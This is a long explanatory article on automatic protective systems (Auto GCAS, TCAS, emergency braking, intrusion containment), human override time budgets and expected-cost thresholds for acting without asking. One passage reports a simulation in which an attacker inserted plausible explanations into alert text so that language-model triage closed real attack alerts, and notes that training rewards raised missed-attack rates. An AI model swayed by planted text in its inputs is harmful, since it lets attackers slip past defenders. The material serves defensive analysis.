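# Automatic protective action faster than human response, and the human power to override it

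## Machines that act before a person can respond

Automatic protective systems detect a danger and act against it without waiting for a person to judge it. Engineers build them for dangers that develop faster than people can respond, such as a dive towards a hillside or a missile a few seconds from a ship. A person can still override most of these systems by stopping, countering or reversing the automatic action. The usefulness of an override depends a good deal on how many seconds the person has to use it.

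Five examples show the range of automatic protective systems. Automatic ground collision avoidance takes the controls and flies an aircraft away from terrain it is about to hit. Aircraft collision advisories instruct the pilots of converging aircraft to climb or descend, but the pilots do the flying. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is close and the driver has not braked enough. Missile defence systems on ships and on land can, in their automatic modes, fire at an incoming missile without a separate human decision for each shot. Intrusion containment isolates a computer, a user account or part of a network when there are signs that an attacker has got in.

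None of these systems strictly requires machine learning. Ground collision avoidance uses fixed rules to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. TCAS II, the traffic-alert and collision avoidance system that issues the collision advisories, also runs on programmed logic; Rosenkrans (2011) put the number of units then aboard aircraft at about 25,000. Missile defences have mostly relied on fixed criteria such as a target's speed and heading. In automatic braking, a learned model typically recognises the pedestrian in the camera image, and fixed rules about the time left to impact trigger the brakes. Intrusion containment relies most on machine learning, both to detect attacks and, more recently, to choose how to respond. An advisory document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023) also distinguishes autonomy from learning. Deterministic software can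 run an autonomous function, and a learned model may only inform a crew. According to the same document, manufacturers hesitate to put machine learning into new aircraft products because certification is still uncertain.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between detecting a danger and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. It is shorter than the time to impact. A diving aircraft, for example, needs a few seconds to pull out, so it has to start well before it would hit the ground.

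Within that time a person has to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guidance circular on avoiding midair collisions by eye, gives a convenient set of figures for these steps. It allows 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1.0 to recognise it as an aircraft, 5.0 to become aware that it is on a collision course, 4.0 to decide which way to turn and 0.4 for the muscles to move. The aircraft then takes another 2.0 seconds to start responding. Understanding the danger and deciding what to do take 9 of the total 12.5 seconds, while moving faster could save at most 0.4.

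Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each cover the last mile between them in about 13 seconds. According to the same circular, eyes need 1 to 2 seconds to refocus from an instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away. A pilot who looks up at that distance is already late, even before allowing time for the aircraft to move out of the way. The 12.5 seconds should be treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the circular gives only typical values, without a range. The FAA took the figures from a Canadian accident investigation, which took them from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center.

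The FAA also starts timing when the object comes into view, and in practice the wait before that can be much longer. In *Applying Eye-Tracking Technology to Explore the Visual Scanning Practices*, Crutchfield, Kang and colleagues (2021) tested retired tower controllers, who were working as FAA instructors, in a realistic simulator with busy daytime traffic. The six scripted abnormal events included a smoking engine, a flock of birds, a vehicle straying near the runway and an aircraft lining up to land on the wrong runway. The researchers measured detection time from the start of each event to the beginning of the controller's last look at it before speaking about it, which they found by running the eye-tracking video backwards from the moment the controller spoke. Average detection time ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event.

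Those are averages per event, so some controllers will have been faster and others slower. They leave out the time between looking and speaking. But a flock of birds may not call for an immediate remark, so some of the delay may reflect the controllers' priorities more than a failure to see. The delays are hard to attribute to inexperience or poor conditions, because the participants were instructors with an average of 26 years in towers, working in good visibility. The researchers also compared the six fastest detectors with the six slowest and found no reliable difference in how they scanned the airfield. With so few people, they could have missed a real difference, but the study did not identify a scanning habit that would reduce 204 seconds to a safe delay.

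Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, cited the range of 14 to 204 seconds in testimony to a US Senate committee in February 2026. She was testifying about the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. According to her testimony, *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. Less than 2 seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight. (This interval does not cleanly measure the controller's reaction to the alert, since the controller recalled noticing the conflict while scanning.) Three seconds after that, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but a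 microphone keyed in the helicopter for 0.8 seconds blocked most of the words. The instructor pilot answered that they had the aircraft in sight. The instructor suggested coming left only about 6 seconds before the impact, after guessing why the controller had asked.

The problem was noticed quickly, and most of the remaining time was spent passing it from one person to another. The NTSB concluded that 20 seconds could still have been enough for either crew to avert the collision if the controller had issued a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction. According to Homendy, the controller asked a question instead because that takes less thought than a full alert, and the controller was handling 12 aircraft at the time.

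When more time is available, a warning may be enough. The FAA's circular cites NTSB studies of past midair collisions in which a cockpit traffic alert would have given more than 20 seconds of warning in most cases, and 30 to 39 seconds in a 2019 collision at Ketchikan, Alaska. That is longer than the 12.5 seconds a pilot needs to respond, so there is no obvious need for a machine to take the controls. Alarms are essential to controllers, but they can also lengthen response times, according to a University of Chicago study for the FAA.

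### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

Several arrangements fall between a machine that only warns and one that acts alone. The usual way of ordering them goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, describes the later ten-level version in plain words. The right-hand column of the table below groups the levels by who holds authority.

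| Level | What the machine does | Division of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The person acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The machine advises |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The machine advises |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The machine advises |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The machine acts with consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | The machine acts unless vetoed |
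| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The machine acts and then reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The machine acts; reporting is partial |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own logic calls for it | The machine acts; reporting is partial |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The machine acts with no override |

A single level of automation for each system proved too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. TCAS II is highly automated in the first three and leaves the fourth to the pilot, while ground collision avoidance automates all four. The model also includes how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, the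 two quantities needed for an expected-cost rule for granting authority.

Levels 7 to 9 of the scale differ only in what the person learns after the machine acts. They don't cover whether anyone can stop the action once it has begun, so a protective system with a working override and one without can both be at level 7.

Level 6 looks like the natural compromise. It gives the person a veto window, a fixed delay in which to cancel an automatic action before it starts. But the window has to fit inside the time budget, because the machine must still act before the last useful moment. Write *B* for the budget, *V* for the veto window and *h* for the time the person needs to notice, understand, decide and press the button. A usable veto requires

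*h* ≤ *V* ≤ *B*.

Consent at level 5 requires *h* ≤ *B*, which is hardly easier to meet. Consent and veto differ in what the machine does when the person doesn't respond in time. If the budget is 6 seconds and the person needs 10.5, the FAA's figure for a pilot's response excluding the aircraft's lag, a machine that needs consent does nothing, and the harm occurs while the person is still thinking. With a veto, the machine acts on its own, as it would at level 7, but later. Lengthening the veto window to 10.5 seconds would give the person time to object, but the action would then come too late to prevent the harm.

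*h* also varies. A good display can shorten it, and checking a machine's proposal can take longer than accepting it. The FAA's design standard describes people accepting automated decisions without cross-checking them, or even despite contradictory evidence. Sharing the work between people and machines does not reliably help either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people and a machine generating options together did significantly worse than either did alone. The experiment used a laboratory control task, not an emergency, but its result is evidence against assuming that a middle level of automation combines the strengths of both.

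Under the same FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. This rule seems to forbid much of what protective systems do. It is sensible when the person has time to act on the suggestion, but it has no exception for cases where the person does not, such as ground collision avoidance. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA on certifying the technology for light aircraft, reports that automatic recovery significantly reduced military fighter crashes into terrain after manual systems had not reduced them as much as the services wanted. In light aircraft, such crashes remain too common even with terrain warnings installed. If the pilot receives the advice and the aircraft still hits the ground, limiting automation to suggestions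 has not avoided the risk.

### Four ways to go wrong

People tend to call any unwanted automatic action a false alarm, which lumps together failures with different remedies.

A nuisance activation occurs when a system works as designed but its action is unnecessary in the circumstances, as when a smoke alarm detects real smoke from burnt toast. An erroneous activation comes from a fault or false data, as when the same alarm sounds in clean air because its sensor has failed. Repairing the sensor prevents only the erroneous alarm. American rules for cockpit alerts in large aircraft also treat the two separately (FAA, 2022). Designers must prevent unnecessary alerts and give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert caused by a failure.

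The other two terms describe what happens to people and property. Induced harm is harm that the protective action creates where there was no danger, such as water damage when a sprinkler opens in a room with no fire. Nuisance and erroneous activations can both cause it, though many of both cause only annoyance. Unresolved harm is harm that the system tried but failed to prevent, as when a sprinkler opens and the house still burns down.

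LeClair and colleagues treat nuisance activations, collisions caused by an erroneous activation, and performance against real collisions as separate matters to assess in ground collision avoidance. An FAA evaluation of a NASA-designed system on a general aviation airplane focused on protection and nuisance. Acting earlier improves protection, but it also interrupts more pilots who were about to turn away themselves.

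### An override that comes too late

An override requires the same steps from a person as any other response. The person must notice that the machine has acted, understand that the action is wrong, decide to counter it and do so, and the system must then respond. If this takes longer than the time in which the harm is still preventable, the override cannot prevent that harm, however prominent the button. Overriding is also harder than an ordinary response because the person must judge both the danger and the machine's response to it. This requires what human-factors specialists call mode awareness, a correct understanding of what the automation is doing and why.

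People sometimes have more time to override an automatic action than the machine had to prevent the danger. A driver whose car brakes hard for a shadow has at most a second or two to press the accelerator before the car may be hit from behind. But when security software wrongly disconnects a company's server, the harm lasts as long as the server stays off, so an engineer who reconnects it after twenty minutes still shortens the outage. Late reversal is useful in that case, though it doesn't give the engineer control over the original decision.

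Keeping an unusable override also creates a problem, because it leaves a person responsible for a machine they can only watch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, made the general point that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially problematic when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. In early simulation results on drone traffic, from the same *ISAP 2021 Proceedings* as the tower study, a human supervisor who stayed accountable had more monitoring to do when automation took over most of the response to a failure. Where there is too little time for a person to use an override, people have to exercise control earlier, by choosing the conditions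 under which the machine may act.

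## How to decide whether the machine should act without asking

When an alarm goes off, a protective system can act at once or wait for a person. The action itself may cause harm, but if the danger is real, waiting allows time for damage. Decision theorists compare such choices by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, on the evidence available when the alarm sounds. Let *D* be the extra damage that a real danger does while the machine waits for a person, and *C* the cost of acting when there is no danger. Assume for now that the person always gets the answer right in the end. Acting at once then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Acting at once is better when

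*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

Isolating a computer also interrupts work when the attack is real. But a person would have isolated it a little later anyway, so the interruption doesn't count against letting the machine act without asking.

Suppose a laptop shows signs of an intruder. If the machine disconnects it needlessly, the owner loses some working time, so let *C* = 1. An intruder who stays connected while an analyst investigates may steal passwords and reach other machines, so let *D* = 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the central login server goes offline instead, nobody in the company can sign in, so let *C* = 500. An intruder there also does far more damage, so let *D* = 500. The threshold is 50%. Even though an intruder is more harmful on the server, the probability of an intrusion must be about 25 times as high there before the machine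 should act alone.

A company that uses one threshold for every device will therefore handle some of them wrongly. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, isolating the laptop has an expected loss of 0.9, against 5 for waiting. Isolating the server has an expected loss of 450, against 50 for waiting. On this alarm, a 2% threshold would take the server down, and a 50% threshold would leave the laptop connected. A threshold of 99%, the confidence figure given for one commercial containment product, is right only where the loss from a wrong action is 99 times the loss from the delay.

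Some recent research designs set costs device by device. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tested automated defenders on a practice network, rated each class of computer by how important it was to keep it available. Shutting down an application cost the full rating, and restricting its network connections cost half. *ADAPTD* (2026) sets separate costs for a compromised part of the network, for traffic that the defender blocks and for reinstalling software on a machine that was never infected. A milder action lowers the threshold for acting if it stops the intruder just as well. For example, if restricting the login server's connections costs 250, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. If the restriction prevents only half the damage, the threshold returns to 50%.

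### When the person is late or wrong

People also miss real dangers and approve unnecessary actions. Let *m* be the probability that the person fails to stop a real danger, either by misjudging it or by answering after the time budget has run out, and let *L* be the full loss that follows. Let *f* be the probability that the person approves an action when there is no danger. Waiting now costs *p*[(1 − *m*)*D* + *mL*] + (1 − *p*)*fC*, and acting at once is better when

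*p* > (1 − *f*)*C* / [(1 − *f*)*C* + (1 − *m*)*D* + *mL*].

Both kinds of error lower the threshold, because they make asking less valuable. If the analyst for the login server misses 20% of real attacks, at a full loss of 2,000, and wrongly approves 10% of unnecessary isolations, the threshold drops from 50% to 36%. If nobody can answer within the time budget, *m* is 1 and asking is no better than letting the harm happen. A person who approves everything brings the threshold to zero, since asking them only adds delay. (The formula compares acting with asking. When *p* is low enough, ignoring the alarm may be cheaper than either.)

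The machine's alarms can make the person's errors worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice. It cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) showing that a person with an automated aid may do better than a person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. So an engineer who makes a detector more sensitive, to catch more attacks, may also raise *m*.

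### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The probability *p* is easy to confuse with the detector's accuracy. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, one of which is under attack, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy devices. On average, the detector raises 0.99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 9%. Overlooking how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

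When only 9% of alarms are real, the company should still isolate an ordinary laptop on a single alarm. It will wrongly disconnect about ten laptops for every one it rightly disconnects, but the benefit outweighs the disruption. It should not isolate the login server on the same evidence. For 99% of alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about one in a million. If the 0.1% applies to each hourly check rather than each daily one, the company gets about 240 false alarms a day instead of ten.

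In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through a similar calculation for a small network that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, so one entry in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the catch rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%.

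Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do. Several detectors with results published at the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the target. Those detectors are long out of date, and Axelsson called the assumed attack frequencies subjective, but the arithmetic still applies to any detector of rare events.

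Detecting attacks without raising too many false alarms also gets harder as an organisation grows. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and measured the share of attacks that each detection system found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. For one system, the share fell from 62% to 32% when Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten.

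One way to lower the false alarm rate is to require two signs of an attack. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for limiting autonomous cyber defence, recommends two independent indicators of ransomware before a machine contains anything. If each indicator has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the two are independent, both will raise a false alarm at once only one time in a million. The catch rate falls only from 99% to 98%. Precision rises from 9% to 99%, but almost all of that gain depends on the indicators being independent.

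### Assigning authority in advance

The threshold rule handles one alarm at a time, but designers often have to decide beforehand whether a person or a machine will do a job. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave an expected-value criterion for this choice. It uses the human's and the automation's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure (its probability before any alarm).

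In a simple version, let *q* be the prior probability, *m* and *f* the rates of misses and false alarms, and the subscripts *h* and *a* the human and the automation. With *L* as the loss from a miss, the automation should have the job when

*q*(*m*ₕ − *m*ₐ)*L* > (1 − *q*)(*f*ₐ − *f*ₕ)*C*.

The left side is what the automation saves by missing fewer real failures, and the right side is what its extra false alarms cost. Suppose again that one device in 10,000 is under attack. The machine misses 1% of attacks and wrongly isolates 0.1% of healthy devices; a human team misses 30% and wrongly isolates 0.01%. For laptops, with *L* = 100 and *C* = 1, automation saves 0.0029 per device and costs 0.0009, so the machine should have the job. For login servers, with *L* = 2,000 and *C* = 500, it saves 0.058 and costs 0.45, so the team should keep it, even though the team misses thirty times as many attacks.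 (Judging a whole system in service takes another measure, the ratio of the risk with the system to the risk without it.)

A fixed assignment can still be wrong at particular moments. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical model of an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin any stop. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation (a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure), and for pilots who hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is right.

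Within this model, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over the decision. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. This fits the threshold rule, because a second's delay does little harm far below V1, but close to V1 stopping may no longer be the right choice by the time the pilot decides to do it.

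A pilot who sees "Engine failure" should abort the takeoff before V1 and continue it after V1, but pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. Adding a plain "Go" or "Abort" to the display, as Inagaki proposed, might help while leaving the pilot in authority throughout. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than transferring authority between pilot and computer.

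These results conflict with a common principle of human-centred automation, that a person must always have the final say. One alternative is to let the person decide when to hand over control. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, objected that people who most need help have little attention left for managing it. In one study, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch the automation on. But in others, leaving the choice to them worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they should have. Inagaki's case for letting the machine take over is strongest when time is very short and the person is likely to hesitate, and it doesn't extend to every busy operator.

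The best arrangement also depends on what the designers want to minimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear reactor. The expected completion time was shortest when the machine acted unless the operator vetoed it, but the operator's mental workload was lowest when the machine acted first and reported afterwards.

### Costs that nobody knows well

In Canale's simulation, human review of every alert dealt with 32 attack cases in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment dealt with only 17, but in a median of 8.9 minutes, and took about two wrongful actions a day. To apply the rule, a company would also have to know how much harm results from twenty more minutes of an intruder's access and from a wrongful action, both of which are much harder to measure than response times.

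*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) uses the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts to estimate how probable an attack must be before the machine should act without asking. MGM, a casino company, shut down its own systems by hand and lost over $100 million. The paper sets the cost of early containment at $15 million, the expected loss at $92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 73.9%. Dividing $15 million by 73.9% of the expected loss gives a threshold of 21.9%. In the paper's model, a single suspicious login alert raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 37.9%, which is enough for the machine to isolate the network.

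The result depends heavily on the $15 million, which is a poor estimate of what containment costs. It comes from the ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, paid that year. When Hossain and Calboreanu tried $5 million instead, the threshold fell to 7.3%. At $45 million it rose to 65.7%, which the single alert would not meet. The calculation also counts the attacker's chance of success twice, since the $92.58 million already includes it. Counting it once gives a threshold of about 16%.

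Their formula has no *C* in the denominator because it compares containment with doing nothing, rather than with waiting for a person who might contain the attack later. The choice of alternative can change the decision. Suppose an alarm on the login server is 30% likely to be real, and an attack that nobody stops causes a loss of 2,000. Isolating the server costs 500 whether or not the attack is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 600. Waiting for a reliable analyst has an expected cost of 300, because a real attack then costs 500 in damage during the delay and 500 for the later isolation. Immediate isolation is therefore better than doing nothing but worse than asking the analyst.

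Expected cost can also understate the importance of a very large, very rare loss. A company that one bad outage could bankrupt may reasonably accept a higher average cost to avoid it. Hossain and Calboreanu cap the losses in their simulation and acknowledge that losses from catastrophic attacks may exceed such caps. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

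### Shared errors and deliberate deception

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and a detector's confidence score often isn't one. In Canale's experiments, small language models read alerts and decided whether to close them or send them to an analyst. After further training on examples, the models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, which made the figure useless for setting a threshold.

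Training can also build in a threshold by accident. Canale used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and gained half a point for sending one to review. Under those rewards, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to review whenever *p*, the probability of a real attack, is below 40%. That threshold is high if a missed attack does serious harm. On attack types that the model had not seen in training, it wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% afterwards. Canale gives the rewards as a likely but unproven explanation for the increase.

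Even a well-calibrated detector's false alarm rate can rise over time. Canale set a malware detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate reached 0.62% in one later month. In the company with 10,000 devices, that increase would lower precision from 9% to about 1.6%, below even the laptop's 2% threshold.

The same error can also affect many devices at once. Canale tested a malware classifier on harmless programs built with a set of software tools that was absent from its training data. It gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. If a company installed one of these misclassified programs on 10,000 laptops, the classifier would wrongly give the same high score on every laptop. Isolating all of them would do far more than 10,000 times the harm of isolating one, since the whole company would stop working and the support staff could not reconnect everyone quickly. A threshold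 for each device cannot prevent this, so the machine also needs a limit on how many devices it may isolate at once.

Two indicators can share a cause in the same way. *SecODD* gives a hypothetical example in which staff are carrying out an approved migration, and a machine isolates an important server because many files are being renamed, a common sign of ransomware. A second indicator that also responds to mass file changes would add little evidence of an attack. A record of approved maintenance would help more. *SecODD* recommends reducing the machine's authority when that information is missing, and suspending it after repeated false positives on the same class of important device.

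Attackers can deliberately make an attack look innocent, which lowers the machine's estimate of *p*. Canale let a simulated attacker put plausible explanations into the text that a language model would read, see the verdict and try again. Not counting alerts that it closed without any deception, a weaker model closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Google's Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt, and that figure did not rise within four attempts.

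An attacker can also push the estimate up. If imitating an intrusion is enough to make a company disconnect its own login server, the attacker can cause the outage without breaking into the server. Raising the threshold gives some protection but makes it easier for a disguised attack to get through. It is safer to rely on evidence the attacker cannot write, and to fix in advance what the model may decide. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, whatever the model would have concluded, and the simulated attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted.

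## Choosing the moment to take over: automatic ground collision avoidance

An aircraft with an accurate map and a good position fix can predict a collision with the ground much more reliably than security software can recognise an intruder, because nobody is trying to disguise the terrain. The hard part is timing. Military pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled them away every time would be useless to them.

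Air forces use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot has passed out, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in a target. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts a pilot's total incapacitation after a blackout in a hard turn at 28 seconds, during which the pilot cannot respond to a warning.

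The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground instead. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it, and the Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of disorientation accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not compared the accidents with the number of hours flown. After including the hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

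### From prediction to recovery

The computer keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape now, rather than just extending the present path to see where it meets the ground. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, describes the steps in *GCAS details*. The predicted path is a string of points, each with a latitude, a longitude, an altitude and an estimate of its possible error. The inputs include speed, bank angle, vertical speed, weight, air density and wind. Engineers fit the prediction to recorded escape manoeuvres and hold some recordings back to check it.

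For each point, the computer looks up the highest stored terrain within a circle as wide as the uncertainty in position. It then adds a clearance buffer to cover errors in navigation, prediction and the map, as well as the height the aircraft loses while the computers pass the command along. In the open-source version, the buffer is a couple of hundred feet. The system takes over when part of the escape path drops below the terrain height plus the buffer.

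On the F-16, the system first prompts the pilot to pull up, and takes over if the pilot does nothing. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery begins the moment the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear. The pilot then gets control back.

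Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor, in another jet, called repeatedly for the student to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered it until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* appears to describe the same rescue, and adds that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder than the autopilot.

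A pilot may still be unconscious when the recovery ends, since 28 seconds is much longer than a typical pull-up. If the system then hands back control immediately, nobody is flying the aircraft, although it is at least upright and moving away from the ground.

### Why preventing the collision comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
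2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions.

The order of the requirements determines what the system does when they conflict. Suppose the sensor that measures the aircraft's attitude (which way up it is) fails. An autopilot acting on its readings could roll a level aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If the system switches off instead, the pilot faces the same risk as before the Air Force installed it. An unneeded recovery can kill someone who was in no danger, so the system has to forgo some rescues when its data are unreliable.

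Non-interference comes second for a more practical reason. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, pilots turn off automation that constantly interferes with normal flying. Suppose an early-acting system would prevent 98% of crashes if left on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on half their flights. If the danger is the same on every flight, it prevents only 49%. A later-acting system that pilots leave on, and that prevents 90%, is far better. Needless recoveries also add some danger because they can distract or disorient a pilot.

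Crashes are rare compared with dives, so even a system that seldom pulls up needlessly can cause many more nuisance activations than rescues. To take invented rates, if one low dive in 100,000 would end in a crash and the system pulled up needlessly in one dive in 1,000, pilots would experience about 100 nuisance activations for every rescue. Many pilots would have had an attack ruined by the system, and few would ever see it save anyone.

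### How long the system can wait

Take a fighter diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, about 490 knots, with its wings level. It loses 125 m of height every second. If its speed stays constant, a pull-up at *n* g from a dive angle γ loses a height of

*H* = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g the aircraft loses about 210 m and levels out in a little over three seconds. A delay of 1.5 seconds before the pull-up costs another 190 m, nearly as much as the manoeuvre itself.

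With a buffer of 100 m, the automatic pull-up must begin at 310 m above the terrain. The system would have to prompt the pilot at 500 m to allow 1.5 seconds to approve or veto the pull-up, and above 1,600 m to allow the 10.5 seconds that the FAA's figures give for a pilot's response, excluding the aircraft's lag. The FAA figures are for spotting another aircraft, and a trained pilot who hears a command to pull up should be much faster. But a pilot attacking a ground target may well intend to dive below 500 m, so even a prompt at that height would come during many ordinary attacks.

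The probability that the danger is real rises as the aircraft descends, so waiting also provides better evidence without better sensors. At 1,600 m, almost any pilot in a 30-degree dive will pull out unaided. At 310 m, a pilot who has not started to pull up is either planning a very hard recovery or not going to recover in time.

A warning alone is sometimes enough when the pilot is conscious but unaware of the danger. In 2016 an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico failed to notice that the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water at that rate of descent, and that the pilot levelled out by 1,430 feet.

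Faster and steeper dives take more height to recover from. Doubling the speed quadruples the height lost in a pull-up, and steepening the 250 m/s dive from 30 to 60 degrees raises it from 210 m to about 750 m. In 2021 another F-22 was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 mph when the system took control at 4,520 feet above the Pacific. The aircraft bottomed out at 1,730 feet, having lost 2,790 feet. The formula gives about 2,660 feet at 5 g, which is surprisingly close because it leaves out the time to roll upright and the F-22 may not pull exactly 5 g.

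People therefore make nearly all the useful decisions before the dive. Engineers choose the buffer and the force of the pull-up, and commanders decide which aircraft carry the system. F-16 pilots have a checklist item to make sure the system is on. F-22 pilots also set a minimum altitude, because their version uses a fixed floor instead of following the terrain below.

### A formal definition of a nuisance-free manoeuvre

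Pilots dislike a recovery that starts too early. They also dislike one that is too gentle, because they could have waited longer and pulled harder themselves. Altunkaya and Özkol give a formal definition, taken from earlier work, that covers both complaints. Let *z*(*t*) be the aircraft's altitude at time *t*, *T*(*t*) the height of the terrain and *S* the set buffer. A recovery is nuisance-free if

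min |*z*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)| = *S*,

and if at least one control input stays at its maximum or minimum permitted value from the start of the recovery until the closest approach to the ground.

The first condition determines when the recovery starts. With a 100 m buffer, a recovery that clears the ground by 180 m started too early, and one that clears it by 60 m started too late. The second condition rules out a gentle pull-up that starts early and still bottoms out at exactly 100 m above the ground.

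A recovery that meets this definition can still annoy a pilot if the maximum permitted g is low. In the 30-degree dive, a 9 g pull-up loses about 105 m, half as much as one at 5 g, so a pilot ready to pull 9 g could safely start 0.8 seconds later than an autopilot limited to 5 g. The limit is presumably gentler because the system must not harm a pilot who is unconscious or unprepared.

Most published designs meet the timing condition by predicting the whole escape path, which takes a lot of computing. Altunkaya and Özkol use a control barrier function instead. This is a quantity that stays at or above zero while the aircraft is safe, with a rule limiting how fast it may fall. Here the quantity is the height above the buffer, *b* = *z* − (*T* + *S*). Raising the nose does not change the height immediately, so the rule has to include vertical speed (*b*′) and vertical acceleration (*b*″):

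*b*″ + *k*₂*b*′ + *k*₁*b* ≥ 0.

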